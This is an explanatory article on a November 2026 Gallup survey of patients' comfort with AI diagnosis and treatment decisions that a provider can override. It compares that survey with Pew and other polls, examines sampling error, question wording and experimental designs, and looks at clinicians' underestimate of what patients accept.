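# Patients, AI clinical decisions and the doctor's power to override: the Gallup survey of November 2026

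## What Gallup asked and what it found

In November 2026 the polling company Gallup reported that more than half of U.S. adults would be comfortable with artificial intelligence (AI) tools making decisions about their diagnosis or treatment if a provider could review and override those decisions. In American usage, a provider is the doctor, nurse practitioner or other licensed professional responsible for a patient's care. Overriding an AI decision means replacing it with another. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, covered the survey on November 13 for Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, and the consumer health news service HealthDay ran a story the same morning. Gallup also surveyed clinicians, and its own article was about how far they underestimate their patients' comfort.

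Such an answer is called conditional comfort, meaning that the person reports being comfortable only if a stated condition is met. It is narrower than approval of AI in medicine, and how much narrower depends on what respondents pictured when they answered.

### What AI tools do in clinics

American physicians use AI mostly for documentation and summaries rather than for clinical decisions, which are decisions about what illness a patient has or how to treat it. The American Medical Association questioned 1,692 physicians between January 15 and February 2, 2026, for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). More than 80% of them used AI professionally, double the share in 2023, and the average number of uses per physician had risen from 1.1 to 2.3. According to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, the most common use was summarizing medical research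 and standards of care. Nearly 40% of the physicians used AI for this, so fewer must have used it for diagnosis.

Use has probably grown since. Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026), published the day before the Gallup story, covered a different survey and described a surge in use over the year. Many physicians now use AI to review the literature and make clinical decisions, though they worry about its accuracy and its effect on newer employees. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that the share of doctors who had never used AI at work fell from 43% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the share of nurses from 34% to 18%. Wolters Kluwer sells software to clinicians and has a reason to publicize fast adoption, but the AMA's numbers also suggest that use is growing.

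Suppose a patient sees a doctor about a stubborn cough, at a clinic that uses AI at every stage of the visit. An AI scribe drafts the note for the medical record from their conversation. Image-reading software marks a spot on the chest X-ray that might be a tumor. A diagnostic program uses the symptoms and test results to list the most likely diagnoses, then proposes an antibiotic and a dose. Another tool checks the antibiotic against the patient's other medicines. Software also drafts take-home instructions and books the follow-up. Marking the X-ray, listing diagnoses and proposing the drug count as clinical decisions because they bear directly on what the patient has or what to do about it, while drafting the note and instructions and booking the follow-up do not.

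The line between clerical work and clinical decisions is less clear than that suggests. A drug-interaction check looks like a clerical safeguard, but it can lead the doctor to change the prescription. An AI scribe that leaves an allergy out of the note hasn't made a clinical decision, but it may well have made the next one worse. Some image software only moves urgent-looking scans to the top of the radiologist's list, which doesn't determine the diagnosis but strongly affects when it is made.

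In the cough example, the software would ordinarily suggest and the provider would decide. Gallup's question, as Vaidya paraphrases it, instead has the AI tool decide and gives the provider the power to step in. That could describe prior approval, in which nothing the AI proposes takes effect until a provider accepts it, or a system whose decisions go ahead unless somebody objects. If no provider looks at the individual case, the system is autonomous AI. A respondent who heard that a provider "can" review a decision may have assumed that the provider would.

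### How many people, and how Gallup finds them

Several basic facts about the survey remain unconfirmed: who paid for it, when the interviews took place, how many adults answered, how Gallup recruited them and what the margin of sampling error was. Gallup has asked about AI and health before in partnership with West Health, a group of nonprofits, as in *Comfort sharing physical health issues with AI tools*, but that is not evidence that West Health paid for this survey.

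The exact share behind "over half" is uncertain too. The best lead is Yesil (2026), *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, a short post by a physician who researches medical AI. Yesil reports that 36% of primary care clinicians believe their patients are comfortable with AI-driven decisions, and that the gap between patients and clinicians is 20 percentage points. Adding the two gives 56% for patients, though both numbers are presumably rounded, so the share could be anything from 55% to 57%. This agrees with Vaidya's account, but so would 51%, and Yesil never states the patients' share. It is best to treat 56% as probable and not to quote it as Gallup's figure.

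Gallup does much of its polling of American adults through a probability-based panel, a standing group of respondents it recruits by random sampling. The Pew Research Center also has one, the American Trends Panel, which *Methodology* (Pasquini, 2026) describes as nationally representative and made up of randomly selected adults. Pew's survey on AI in health care, published in October 2026, was the panel's 195th wave, or round of questions.

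To build such a panel, a pollster randomly selects households from a list that covers nearly the whole population, usually a list of home addresses, and writes to ask an adult in each to join. People can join only if they are invited. Members answer occasional questionnaires, mostly online, and a careful pollster also accommodates people without internet access, for example by interviewing them by phone. Because the pollster knows each household's chance of selection, it can estimate how far the panel's answers are likely to differ from those of the whole population. It can't do this for an opt-in web poll, which anyone who sees the advertisement can take.

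Random recruitment alone does not make a panel representative, because most people who get the letter ignore it and some who join drop out later. Pollsters correct for this with weights. If young men make up 10% of adults but only 5% of respondents, each young man's answers count double. This works well enough for age or schooling, where the census supplies a target, but less well for traits the census does not record, such as ease with technology. People willing to fill in online questionnaires for years may also be more comfortable than others with a computer weighing in on a diagnosis. If that affects Gallup's figure, it probably raises the reported level of comfort, by an unknown amount.

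The margin of sampling error measures how far a survey figure is likely to be from the true share because of chance in who was sampled. For a share p among n randomly chosen people, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95 out of 100 such samples would give a result within that distance of the true share. With 1,000 respondents and a result of 56%, the margin is 3.1 points, so the true share would probably lie between 53% and 59%. The earlier West Health-Gallup question had 5,633 respondents, and a sample of that size would reduce the margin to 1.3 points. Weighting widens these margins, sometimes by about 40%, because a few heavily weighted respondents can shift the result.

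If 56% is right, "over half" is fairly safe, because a simple random sample of about 265 people would be enough to put 50% just outside the margin of error. If the real figure was 52%, that would take about 2,400 people, and more after weighting. The missing sample size therefore matters for the claim that the figure is over half.

Vaidya also writes that patients are "getting more comfortable" with AI tools making these decisions. Checking this claim requires an earlier result from the same question, and no such result is confirmed. Because chance affects both polls in a comparison, two polls of 1,000 people, each with a result near 50%, have to differ by more than 4.4 points to exceed the usual margin of error. West Health-Gallup also cautions that anyone tracking a trend in its data should consider differences in whether people answered online, on paper or to an interviewer. People tend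 to give a live interviewer more positive answers than they give online.

Differences between groups, such as old and young, are also unconfirmed, and measuring them as precisely as the headline figure would require a larger sample. If 200 of 1,000 respondents were over 65, the margin of error for that group would be about 7 points, and the margin for the difference between it and another group of 200 would be nearly 10.

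### The question

The margin of sampling error doesn't cover faults in the question itself. The exact wording of Gallup's question and the answers it offered are unconfirmed, and reconstructing them from news stories would be guesswork. Vaidya writes that Americans "are comfortable" with AI decisions and, within a few lines, that they "would be fine" with them. These claims differ slightly, and "would be" is the safer reading because most people have never been in the situation the question describes.

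West Health-Gallup's earlier question suggests how much such details can matter. It began "How comfortable or uncomfortable are you sharing your physical health issues" and went on to specify an AI tool or chatbot. People could answer that they were very or somewhat uncomfortable, somewhat or very comfortable, or that the question did not apply to them. There was no midpoint, so people with no settled view had to lean one way or avoid answering. Pollsters commonly add "somewhat" and "very" together when they report a single share. If Gallup did so in November, the comfortable majority might consist largely of people who were only somewhat comfortable. But the earlier question was about sharing information rather than accepting a decision, so it cannot substitute for the November question.

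The most important detail is whether Gallup put the override in the question or in the answers. It may have asked how people would feel about AI decisions that a provider could review and override. Or it may have let people choose between being comfortable in any case, comfortable only with a provider's check, and not comfortable.

In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 25 would accept AI decisions with or without a provider's check, 31 would accept them only with the check, and 44 would refuse either way. If Gallup's question said that a provider could override the AI, 56 of them would count as comfortable. If the override appeared in one of the answers instead, 31 of the same people would say they were comfortable "only if" a provider could step in.

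"Over half, but only if" could mean two things. If the override was in the question, the majority includes an unknown number of people who would have been comfortable without it, and Gallup could have learned how many only by asking again without the override. If the override was in an answer, over half of adults insist on it, and total comfort is higher once people who are comfortable without it are added. Yesil writes that public trust "jumps significantly" when a provider keeps the final say, which suggests that Gallup did have a figure for comfort without the override. Yesil does not give that figure, which would do the most to clarify the finding.

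### What the headlines made of it

Vaidya's headline includes the condition that patients' comfort is "tied to provider oversight". Thompson's (2026) HealthDay story, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, includes it in the summary but not in the headline. A reader who sees only that headline could easily conclude that Americans are ready for an AI doctor. Gallup's finding is about an AI tool used with a provider who can overrule it, and a person may be comfortable with that mainly because of the provider.

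Thompson's headline also differs from Vaidya's and Yesil's accounts. It compares patients' comfort with doctors' comfort, while they both describe a gap between what patients say and what clinicians assume patients would say. A doctor can be comfortable with AI and still expect patients to resist it. Unless Gallup also asked clinicians how they felt about AI decisions, the headline does not follow from the result.

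Yesil's title describes patients as trusting AI, which is again a stronger word than Gallup's. Someone can be comfortable with a new driver because an instructor has a second brake pedal, and that comfort is little evidence of trust in the driver. Further down, Yesil more carefully reads the result as a wish for human judgment over the software's output rather than for autonomous systems. But the post's conclusion that fear of the technology is not what holds back adoption goes too far. If 56% is right and the override was in the question, some 44% of adults did not say they were comfortable even with a provider able to step in. Two weeks earlier, 60% had told Pew that they would feel uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026).

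## Why other polls find most Americans uncomfortable

Pew's result was close to the reverse of Gallup's. Pew asked American adults in June 2026 how they would feel about AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, and 60% said uncomfortable, 30% said comfortable and 10% weren't sure. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) published the figures on October 29 in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. If Gallup's comfortable share was 56%, it was 26 percentage points higher than Pew's. The most likely reason is that Gallup mentioned a provider who could override the AI, and Pew apparently did not.

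### Chance, sampling and timing

Sampling error is far too small to explain a gap of 26 points. Pew interviewed 3,488 adults, and its margin of sampling error is 1.8 points. If Gallup interviewed 1,000 people and weighting widened its margin to 4.3 points, the margin for the difference between the two polls would be √(4.3² + 1.8²), or about 4.7 points. The gap is more than five times as large. Chance would be a plausible explanation only if Gallup had interviewed about 14 people. Even if Gallup's true figure was 51%, the gap would be 21 points.

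Pasquini reports that 86% of the 4,069 panel members Pew picked for this survey completed it, but the response rate is 3% once Pew counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. If the remaining panel is unusually at ease with technology, Pew's figure for comfort is too high. Correcting it would widen the gap between the two polls, since Pew's figure is already the lower one.

Perhaps Gallup reached a different mix of people. The differences between groups in Pew's survey are large enough to make this worth checking, and Pasquini (2026), in *Appendix*, gives the breakdown:

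| Group | Comfortable | Uncomfortable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Men | 36% | 54% | 10% |
| Women | 24% | 65% | 10% |
| Ages 18–29 | 23% | 68% | 9% |
| Ages 30–49 | 29% | 60% | 11% |
| Ages 50–64 | 34% | 55% | 10% |
| Ages 65 and older | 34% | 57% | 9% |
| College graduates | 34% | 59% | 7% |
| Postgraduates | 41% | 53% | 6% |
| White | 31% | 59% | 9% |
| Hispanic | 24% | 64% | 11% |
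| Black | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 39% | 54% | 7% |

Comfort varied more by income than by any other characteristic in the table. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* reports that 43% of higher-income adults were comfortable, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. Even a sample made up entirely of higher-income adults would have been 13 points below Gallup's 56%, so a different mix of respondents can't plausibly explain the whole gap between the two polls.

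Adults under 30 are the least comfortable age group, and the share of them who expect AI to make patients' health worse rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. Adults aged 65 and older have become more optimistic, and 42% now expect AI to improve patients' health, up 8 points from 2022. Among all adults the balance has hardly changed, with 37% expecting better health, 36% worse and 26% not much difference.

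The stability of opinion also counts against timing as an explanation. When Pew asked Americans a similar question about comfort in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable and 39% comfortable (Pew Research Center, 2023). Discomfort was the same three and a half years later, despite the developments in AI over that period. For timing to explain the gap, opinion would have had to swing by 26 points in a few months.

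### What each pollster asked

The most important differences between the polls are in their questions. In the table below, the Gallup wording comes from Vaidya's paraphrase and the Pew wording comes from Pew's published chart, which may not match the question word for word.

| | Gallup | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI | Makes decisions about diagnosis or treatment | The doctor "used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments" |
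| Provider's check | Can review and override | None mentioned |
| "Not sure" as an answer | Unconfirmed | Offered |
| Share comfortable | Over half, probably 56% | 30% |

Gallup's question gave the AI the larger role. A doctor who uses software might only glance at it, whereas software that makes the decision takes over part of the doctor's job. Other things being equal, people should be less comfortable with that, so something else must have outweighed this difference in wording to make Gallup's respondents more comfortable.

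News coverage blurs the point by changing the verb. Thompson opens by saying Americans are comfortable with AI "weighing in" on their healthcare, which is much milder than making decisions about it. Coverage of Pew has used stronger wording. The local news site Fingerlakes1.com wrote that people would be uncomfortable if their provider "relied on" AI, a phrase Pew did use in its 2022 question. Relying on software sounds like deferring to it. If Pew kept that phrase in 2026, some of the 60% may have been objecting to a doctor who had stopped checking the AI's work, which Gallup's question seemed to rule out.

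Gallup's question also specifies that the doctor can override the AI. Pew's describes a doctor who uses AI and could presumably ignore it. Respondents who assumed this would learn nothing new from Gallup's condition, and so should answer both questions the same way. If the condition explains the difference between the two results, then about a quarter of adults did not assume it. This is plausible, because many people have sat across from a doctor who was looking at a screen, and it is easy to imagine that doctor reading out whatever the software proposed.

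Pew's "not sure" answer accounts for at most 10 points of the 26-point gap, even if Gallup didn't offer one. Had Pew made everyone choose, between 30% and 40% would have been comfortable, depending on how the undecided 10% answered. If they had split in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure would have been 33%.

The "not sure" option matters more for the trend. Pew's two shares in 2022 add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for people who were unsure. The comfortable share was 39% in that survey and 30% in 2026, but the uncomfortable share didn't rise. The nine-point difference is close to the 10% who chose "not sure" in 2026, so it may simply reflect unsure people who leaned toward comfortable when they had to choose.

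The answer scale could have a much larger effect. In the same June survey, Pew asked 1,306 people who use chatbots for health reasons how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one. The results in Pew Research Center (2026) were 9% extremely comfortable, 20% very comfortable, 42% somewhat comfortable, 19% not too comfortable and 6% not at all comfortable, with 4% not sure. The share counted as comfortable is 71% if it includes "somewhat comfortable" and 29% if it includes only the top two answers. If Gallup offered a "somewhat comfortable" answer and Pew offered a plain choice between comfortable and uncomfortable, some of the gap between their results could come from people with mild feelings.

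### How both majorities can be real

Gallup's finding that most adults are comfortable and Pew's that most are uncomfortable could both be true of the same people. In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 30 would accept AI in their diagnosis and treatment in any case, 26 would accept it only if a provider could override it, and 44 would not accept it at all. If asked Gallup's question, which mentions the override, 56 would say they were comfortable. If asked Pew's, which doesn't, only 30 would. The other 70 would say they were uncomfortable or not sure, matching the combined total of Pew's 60% and 10%.

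These numbers are only an illustration. They fit the two results because 26 is the difference between them, but other groups of 100 people would fit just as well. For example, suppose that 30 firmly accept AI, 44 firmly reject it and 26 have no settled view. The 26 say they are comfortable when a question mentions a safeguard, and uncomfortable or not sure when it mentions only AI and a diagnosis. The two results would be the same, but nobody in this group would be making the override a condition of accepting AI. Mentioning the software's accuracy or a regulator's approval might have reassured the 26 equally well.

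A clinic would want to know which of these it was dealing with. People who insist on an override will stay comfortable as long as it is there and object if they learn that the clinic has dropped it. People with no settled view could change their minds after one bad news story, whether or not the provider can override the AI.

Some discomfort probably has little to do with wrong decisions, so an override would not remove it. Pew found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable but only 36% expected AI to make patients' health worse, so at least 24% were uncomfortable without expecting worse health. Privacy is one likely reason, since 51% expected AI to worsen the privacy of health information and 8% expected an improvement. Letting a provider reject a bad prescription does not change where the patient's records go. Another likely reason is the relationship with the doctor, which 47% expected to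 get worse and 10% to get better. The provider's involvement might help with that, depending on how much of the visit goes to the patient rather than the software.

The worry about records seems to have grown. In 2022, Pew Research Center found that 37% expected AI to make the security of patients' records worse and 22% expected it to make it better. The rise from 37% to 51% is hard to attribute to the slight change in wording since then, particularly because the new "not sure" answer, which between 22% and 32% of people chose on questions of this kind in 2026, would normally make the other shares smaller.

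A question that puts a doctor in charge of the AI is likely to get a more favorable answer than one that doesn't say who is in charge, and another reason may be that people mistrust doctors less than the other groups involved. At least half of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies, AI companies and the government would handle AI in health care. For doctors, 26% had high confidence, 34% had some and 25% had little or none.

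### When Pew mentioned human review

In another part of the June survey, Pew did ask about human oversight. It named eight tasks and let people choose between AI with a final human review, AI on its own, and no AI. The tasks included scheduling, note-taking, translation, prescription refills, scans, lab results, diagnosis and insurance claims. They do not seem to have included treatment, which is half of Gallup's question.

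Translation was among the most accepted uses. About 52% were open to AI translating for a patient if a human did a final review, 26% were open to it without one, and 12% wanted no AI in it. So 78% accepted some AI, and two thirds of those wanted a person to check it. They wanted this check even for a task many would call clerical, though a mistranslated symptom can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

Analyzing scans and explaining lab results came next, with about half or more open to AI if a human reviewed its work. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* (2026) puts the share at more than half. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in them. Pew's shares for each racial group suggest that around 40% of adults were open to some role for AI in claims, and nearly all of them must have wanted human review. An insurance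 decision can determine whether a patient gets the treatment, although it is not a clinical decision.

The results for scans are the best evidence that mentioning human review affects people's answers. Only 30% of respondents in this survey were comfortable with their doctor using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, yet about half were open to AI analyzing medical scans under human review. Reading a scan is often the main part of making a diagnosis. Both figures come from the same panel in the same week, so neither timing nor recruitment can explain the roughly 20-point difference.

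It is imperfect evidence, however, because the questions differ in wording and scope. It is easier to be "open to" something than "comfortable with" it, and a scan is narrower and more familiar than "diagnoses and treatments". The format probably raised support too. When the options range from full automation to no AI, the middle one looks reasonable, and people without a strong opinion tend to choose it. Some of the support for human review may therefore come from its position in the list.

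The most useful figure to compare with Gallup's would be the share of people open to AI making a diagnosis with human review, but it is unconfirmed. Yam and colleagues write that people are less open to AI in decisions that directly drive diagnoses, and they describe views of AI diagnosing on its own as tepid. Heath (2026) goes further in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, reporting that people are not comfortable with AI diagnosing conditions or deciding claims "even with a human in the loop". If a majority did refuse AI diagnosis under human review, that would contradict Gallup, and the doctor's stated power to override could not explain the difference between the two polls.

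Heath's sentence is probably too strong. It also covers insurance claims, for which 46% ruled AI out, a large minority. Heath may also have combined the task list with the separate finding that 60% were uncomfortable, which came from a question that didn't mention a human check. Still, people were less open to AI for diagnosis, which is a reason for caution about Gallup's majority. People who welcome a human check on a machine's translation may not think a check is enough for a diagnosis.

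Openness to AI also varied with income and education in all eight tasks. For prescription refills, 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. Asian adults were the most receptive to AI in insurance decisions, at 65%, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of White and 39% of Black adults. A headline figure for "Americans" combines groups that disagree quite sharply, and the people least comfortable with AI include many who have the least choice of doctor.

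### Being told, and having a say

Gallup's condition gives the provider the power to override. Pew also asked what patients want for themselves, and published those answers in August. The answers come from the same June interviews as the October report, so they add detail but are not a second survey.

Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) reported in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% call it extremely or very important that a provider tells them when AI plays a part in their care. Only 7% called it not too important or not at all important. Pew also asked half the sample, 1,737 people, whether a provider should disclose particular uses of AI. The share saying yes was 81% for making a diagnosis and for analyzing scans, 80% for explaining lab results, 72% for note-taking, 64% for refills and 56% for scheduling an appointment. A majority wants disclosure even for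 scheduling, but people evidently care more about it as the AI gets closer to a clinical decision.

Most people feel they have little or no say in whether a provider uses AI in their healthcare. In Pew's survey, 53% said they had not too much say or none, 16% said some, and 17% said quite a bit or a great deal. When Pew offered two statements, 63% chose the one saying they would like more say, and 21% chose the one saying they were comfortable with the amount they had.

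A patient can want to decide whether the clinic uses AI at all and still give Gallup a comfortable answer. The override in Gallup's question lets the provider disagree with the software, but it doesn't give the patient that choice, and the patient may never learn that the software was used. When Pew asked whether any provider had ever used AI as part of the respondent's care, 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% weren't sure. According to the AMA, more than 80% of physicians now use AI professionally, so many of those who said no are probably mistaken.

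Even among the 607 people who knew AI had been used in their care, only 22% said they understood extremely or very well how their providers had used it. So most respondents to either poll were imagining the situation. Answers about imagined situations depend heavily on the details in the question, which is another reason to expect that mentioning the doctor's power to override had a large effect on Gallup's result.

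### Other polls and their wording

A third poll falls between Gallup and Pew. The Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center commissioned the polling firm SSRS to survey a probability-based sample of 1,007 adults from January 16 to 20, 2026, and 42% were open to AI as part of their care. One might expect a higher figure, since "open to" is a low bar and "part of their care" could mean anything from scheduling to surgery. Pew found 78% open to AI translation. People seem to react worse to AI in general than to a specific use of it, perhaps because a vague question lets them picture the use they like least.

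Ohio State's first poll, in 2024, found 52% open to AI. If that sample was about as large, a fall of 10 points is more than chance would normally produce, even after allowing for weighting. The share who believed that AI can make some health processes more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%. These declines fit poorly with Vaidya's remark that patients are getting more comfortable with AI decisions, and Pew's discomfort figure, unchanged since 2022, doesn't support it either. People may have grown more comfortable with supervised AI while becoming less open to AI in general.

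The survey company Verasight asked about treatment. According to its *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), 62.9% of 1,000 adults would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. Majorities also trusted only human providers with medication concerns, emotional support and decisions about whether a medicine is necessary. These results can be consistent with Gallup's majority, because somebody who wants the doctor to have the last word could easily choose "only a human provider" in Verasight's survey and also tell Gallup that an AI decision is fine if the doctor can override it. The doctor settles the dose in both answers, but only Gallup offered an arrangement involving both the doctor and the software.

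Other pollsters explicitly ask about AI without oversight. YouGov asked Americans what they would let AI do without any human review or oversight, and 65% said they definitely would not let it fly a passenger plane they were on. A medical version of that question would remove the oversight that Gallup's question includes, and would very likely find a large majority uncomfortable. Both results would be valid, but a reader who saw only one would get a misleading idea of what people think about AI in medicine.

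Some of the discomfort in these polls may be with AI in general rather than with its use in medicine. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,500 adults in March 2026 and found that people who wouldn't want AI handling their finances or driving their taxi were also more likely to say that the military shouldn't use it for analysis. This suggests that many people apply a general feeling about AI to whatever use they are asked about. The fewer details a question gives about the doctor, the task and the safeguards, the more their answers are likely to depend on that feeling.

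### Isolating the effect of the override

The doctor's power to override might explain the gap between the Gallup and Pew results, but comparing the two polls can't show how much of the gap it explains, because the questions also differ in their verb and perhaps their answer scale. To measure the effect of the override condition alone, a pollster has to change only that condition.

The simplest way to test the effect of the wording is a split-ballot experiment, in which the pollster randomly assigns each respondent in a sample one of two versions of a question. Half might read that an AI tool would make decisions about their diagnosis or treatment. The other half would read the same sentence, plus a statement that their provider could review and override those decisions. Because the assignment is random, the two halves should be alike in age, income and attitude to technology, apart from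 chance differences. Any difference in comfort beyond the margin of error is then the effect of the added words.

An ordinary sample would be enough for this. With 1,737 people in each half, the number Pew used for its detailed disclosure question, the margin of error for the difference would be about 3.3 points before weighting. That is small enough to clearly detect an effect of 10 points, let alone one near 26.

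One further version of the question could say that a provider must approve each decision before it takes effect, and another that no provider will look at the case. If comfort was the same under "can override" and "must approve", people would appear not to distinguish between a provider who may step in and one who always checks. If comfort was similar whether the question left out the provider or said that none would look, that would mean people do not assume a human check unless told about one. A version that replaced the override with another reassurance, such as a statement about accuracy, would help distinguish people who insist on a provider from those whom any safeguard would satisfy. Four versions across a sample of Pew's size would leave 872 people in each group, with a margin of error of about 4.7 points on the difference between any two groups.

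A vignette experiment does the same thing with a short story instead of a bare question. Respondents might read about a patient with a stubborn cough whose clinic uses AI to choose an antibiotic. The researcher randomly varies whether the doctor reviews the choice, how serious the illness is and how often the software is right. The story makes the situation easier to picture, and varying the details can show whether the override matters more for a suspected tumor than for a cough. But the result may depend on the story used.

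Comfort questions also let respondents ask for an override without giving anything up, whereas in a real clinic a doctor's review takes time that somebody has to pay for. A conjoint experiment deals with this by asking people to choose between two imaginary clinics that differ in features such as who makes the final decision, the length of the wait, the price of the visit and the accuracy of the diagnoses. The researcher sets each feature at random and asks each person to make several choices. If people picked clinics with an override 60% of the time and clinics without one 40% of the time, averaged over the other features, the effect of the override would be 20 percentage points. The same choices would show how many extra days people would wait for a doctor's review, or how much accuracy they would give up to have one.

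## How well clinicians judge what patients accept

Gallup surveyed clinicians separately. The Axios newsletter *Future of Health Care* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) credits both surveys jointly to West Health and Gallup, and describes the clinicians as more than 1,000 primary care physicians. It also calls them "health providers", and Yesil calls them primary care clinicians, so the sample may have included nurse practitioners as well as doctors. How Gallup recruited them is unconfirmed.

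The newsletter also confirms the adult figure of 56%, from a survey of 5,330 people. Other coverage left out that this figure covers only adults who had seen a primary care provider in the past year. It is therefore a better match for clinicians' guesses about their patients than a figure for all adults would be.

Yesil is the only source for the finding that 36% of clinicians believe their patients are comfortable with AI-driven decisions. Owens and Bettelheim's 56% is exactly 20 points higher, which matches the perception gap Yesil reported, so 36% is very probably the figure Gallup published. Chance can't explain a 20-point gap. The margin of error for the difference would be about 5 points even if only half of the 5,330 adults had seen a provider and weighting widened the margins by 40%.

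### Which headline the data support

The 36% figure measures what clinicians think their patients feel, so it supports Vaidya's account but not Thompson's headline that patients are more comfortable than doctors. None of the coverage gives a figure for clinicians' own comfort with AI decisions, and it is unconfirmed whether Gallup asked about it. The high share of clinicians who use AI doesn't show that they are comfortable with AI decisions, since a doctor may use a chatbot to look up a drug and still dislike software choosing the drug.

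Other recent surveys suggest that clinicians are keener on medical AI than patients are. EMARKETER's *Physicians are more bullish on AI in healthcare than patients* reports that 63% of healthcare professionals and 48% of patients were optimistic that AI could improve care. Philips, which sells medical equipment, ran that survey between December 2024 and March 2025. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 76% of physicians saw AI as an advantage in their ability to care for patients, up from 65% in 2023. More of them expected AI to help their relationship with patients than to harm it, while far more of Pew's respondents expected harm than help.

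Older evidence fits Thompson's headline better. In an interview with the medical news site Healio (2023), a researcher named Gertz described a survey in which health professionals were more likely than other respondents to believe AI would do more harm than good. But over 80% of those professionals did not use AI in their practice.

None of these surveys asked about AI making a decision that a provider could override. Doctors could be optimistic about AI in general and still be less comfortable than patients with that arrangement, particularly since 40% of physicians in the AMA survey were equally concerned and excited about AI. Thompson's headline could be true, but the published figures don't show it.

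### Whether the gap is real

The comparison between patients and clinicians is fair only if Gallup described the same arrangement to both. Adults answered about AI decisions that a provider could change or override. Yesil's summary of the clinicians' answer mentions only "AI-driven decisions", and the exact wording of the question is unconfirmed. If Gallup left out the override, clinicians were estimating their patients' comfort with something that patients like much less. When Pew asked without mentioning an override, 30% were comfortable. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in four were comfortable with doctors' use of AI.

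| Measure of public comfort | Share comfortable | Clinicians' 36% by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions that a provider can override (West Health-Gallup) | 56% | 20 points lower |
| Doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments (Pew) | 30% | 6 points higher |
| Doctor using AI (Handler and colleagues) | About 25% | About 11 points higher |

Compared with either of the lower figures, clinicians' estimates of what patients accept would look slightly too high. But Gallup's article was about providers underestimating patients, and a pollster planning that comparison would normally describe the same arrangement to both groups, so both questions probably included the override.

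Another problem is that 56% is a share of patients while 36% is a share of clinicians, so the gap between them doesn't measure how wrong the clinicians are. A gap could appear even if every clinician knew exactly how many of their own patients were comfortable. Suppose that share varied between practices in a bell curve around 56%, with about two thirds of practices falling between 46% and 66%. If clinicians answered "my patients are comfortable" whenever more than half were, about 73% would give that answer. If they gave it only when at least 60% of their patients were comfortable, about 34% would, which is very close to Gallup's 36%.

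The real error could be much larger than 20 points or close to zero, depending on how clinicians understood the question. If they pictured a typical patient, most of them should have answered "comfortable", and 36% would be a serious underestimate. Clinicians could have been about right if they answered "comfortable" only when they thought a clear majority of their patients would be. A better question would ask each clinician how many out of 100 patients would be comfortable. An average answer of 36 would then mean that clinicians underestimated by 20 points.

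Clinicians also see a different mix of people from the one a pollster reaches, because older and sicker people visit more often. Gallup surveyed only people with a recent visit, which removes part of this difference, but it still counts someone who came once in the year the same as someone who came every month. In a hypothetical practice, 80 healthy patients come once a year and 20 sick ones come six times. If 60% of the healthy patients and 40% of the sick ones are comfortable, then 56% of patients are comfortable, but they make only 48% of the visits. A clinician who judged from a typical day would be 8 points below the survey even after reading every patient correctly. If sick patients were the more comfortable group, the clinician's estimate would be above the survey result instead, and there is no good evidence here on whether illness makes patients more or less comfortable.

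The evidence on age conflicts. In Pew's survey, adults over 65 were slightly more comfortable than average, at 34%, so a practice with mostly older patients should be a little more accepting, and its clinicians should underestimate that acceptance by a little more. But Wolters Kluwer's *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension* reports that patients aged 55 and up are generally less comfortable than younger ones. It asked about uses such as transcribing visits, answering patients' emails and getting insurers' advance approval for treatment. Pew's survey is the better guide because its question was closer to Gallup's and its sample was random. Even a practice made up entirely of people over 65 would differ from Pew's average by only 4 points.

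Patients who object may also be more likely to speak up. If 10 patients in 100 complain about an AI tool, 5 praise it and 85 say nothing, a doctor hears two complaints for every compliment and could easily conclude that most patients dislike it. This would make clinicians underestimate patients' comfort with AI, which could produce a real gap between clinicians' estimates and patients' views, rather than one caused by how Gallup measured them.

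Patients seem to keep quiet about using AI. When the AMA asked physicians about patients' own use of it, 29% said no patient had told them about using AI. Only 8% said most of their patients were open about it, though 30% thought most were probably using it. That estimate looks too high compared with West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), which reports that one in four U.S. adults had used AI for health information or advice. Doctors who hear little from patients may therefore overestimate some things and underestimate others.

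Doctors could ask patients what they accept, but some aren't confident talking about AI. *Penn State Study Finds a Gap Between AI Willingness and Confidence* (Deans, 2026) describes a survey of doctors, advanced practitioners and trainees at Penn State Health. Of 299 respondents, 72 were highly willing to use AI but lacked confidence discussing it. The evidence is weak because the researchers collected it in 2024 and only 8.6% of the people they invited were in the final sample.

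Clinicians probably underestimate how many patients would accept AI decisions that a doctor can override. It is much less certain that they underestimate it by 20 points.

### Clinicians' use of AI and their training

Owens and Bettelheim confirm that 89% of the clinicians had used an AI tool or chatbot for work in the past year and 20% had received formal training. The most common uses were finding information about medications (78%) and about symptoms or health conditions (76%). About half had used AI to write clinical notes, and nearly half to write patient instructions or to record and transcribe appointments. 53% had used it to review test results, scans or imaging, which is much closer to making a clinical decision than writing notes is.

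The AMA's figures are lower, and its headline figure of "over 80%" of physicians is too high. The 81% behind it includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who had brought at least one AI use into their practice was 72%, up from 38% in 2023.

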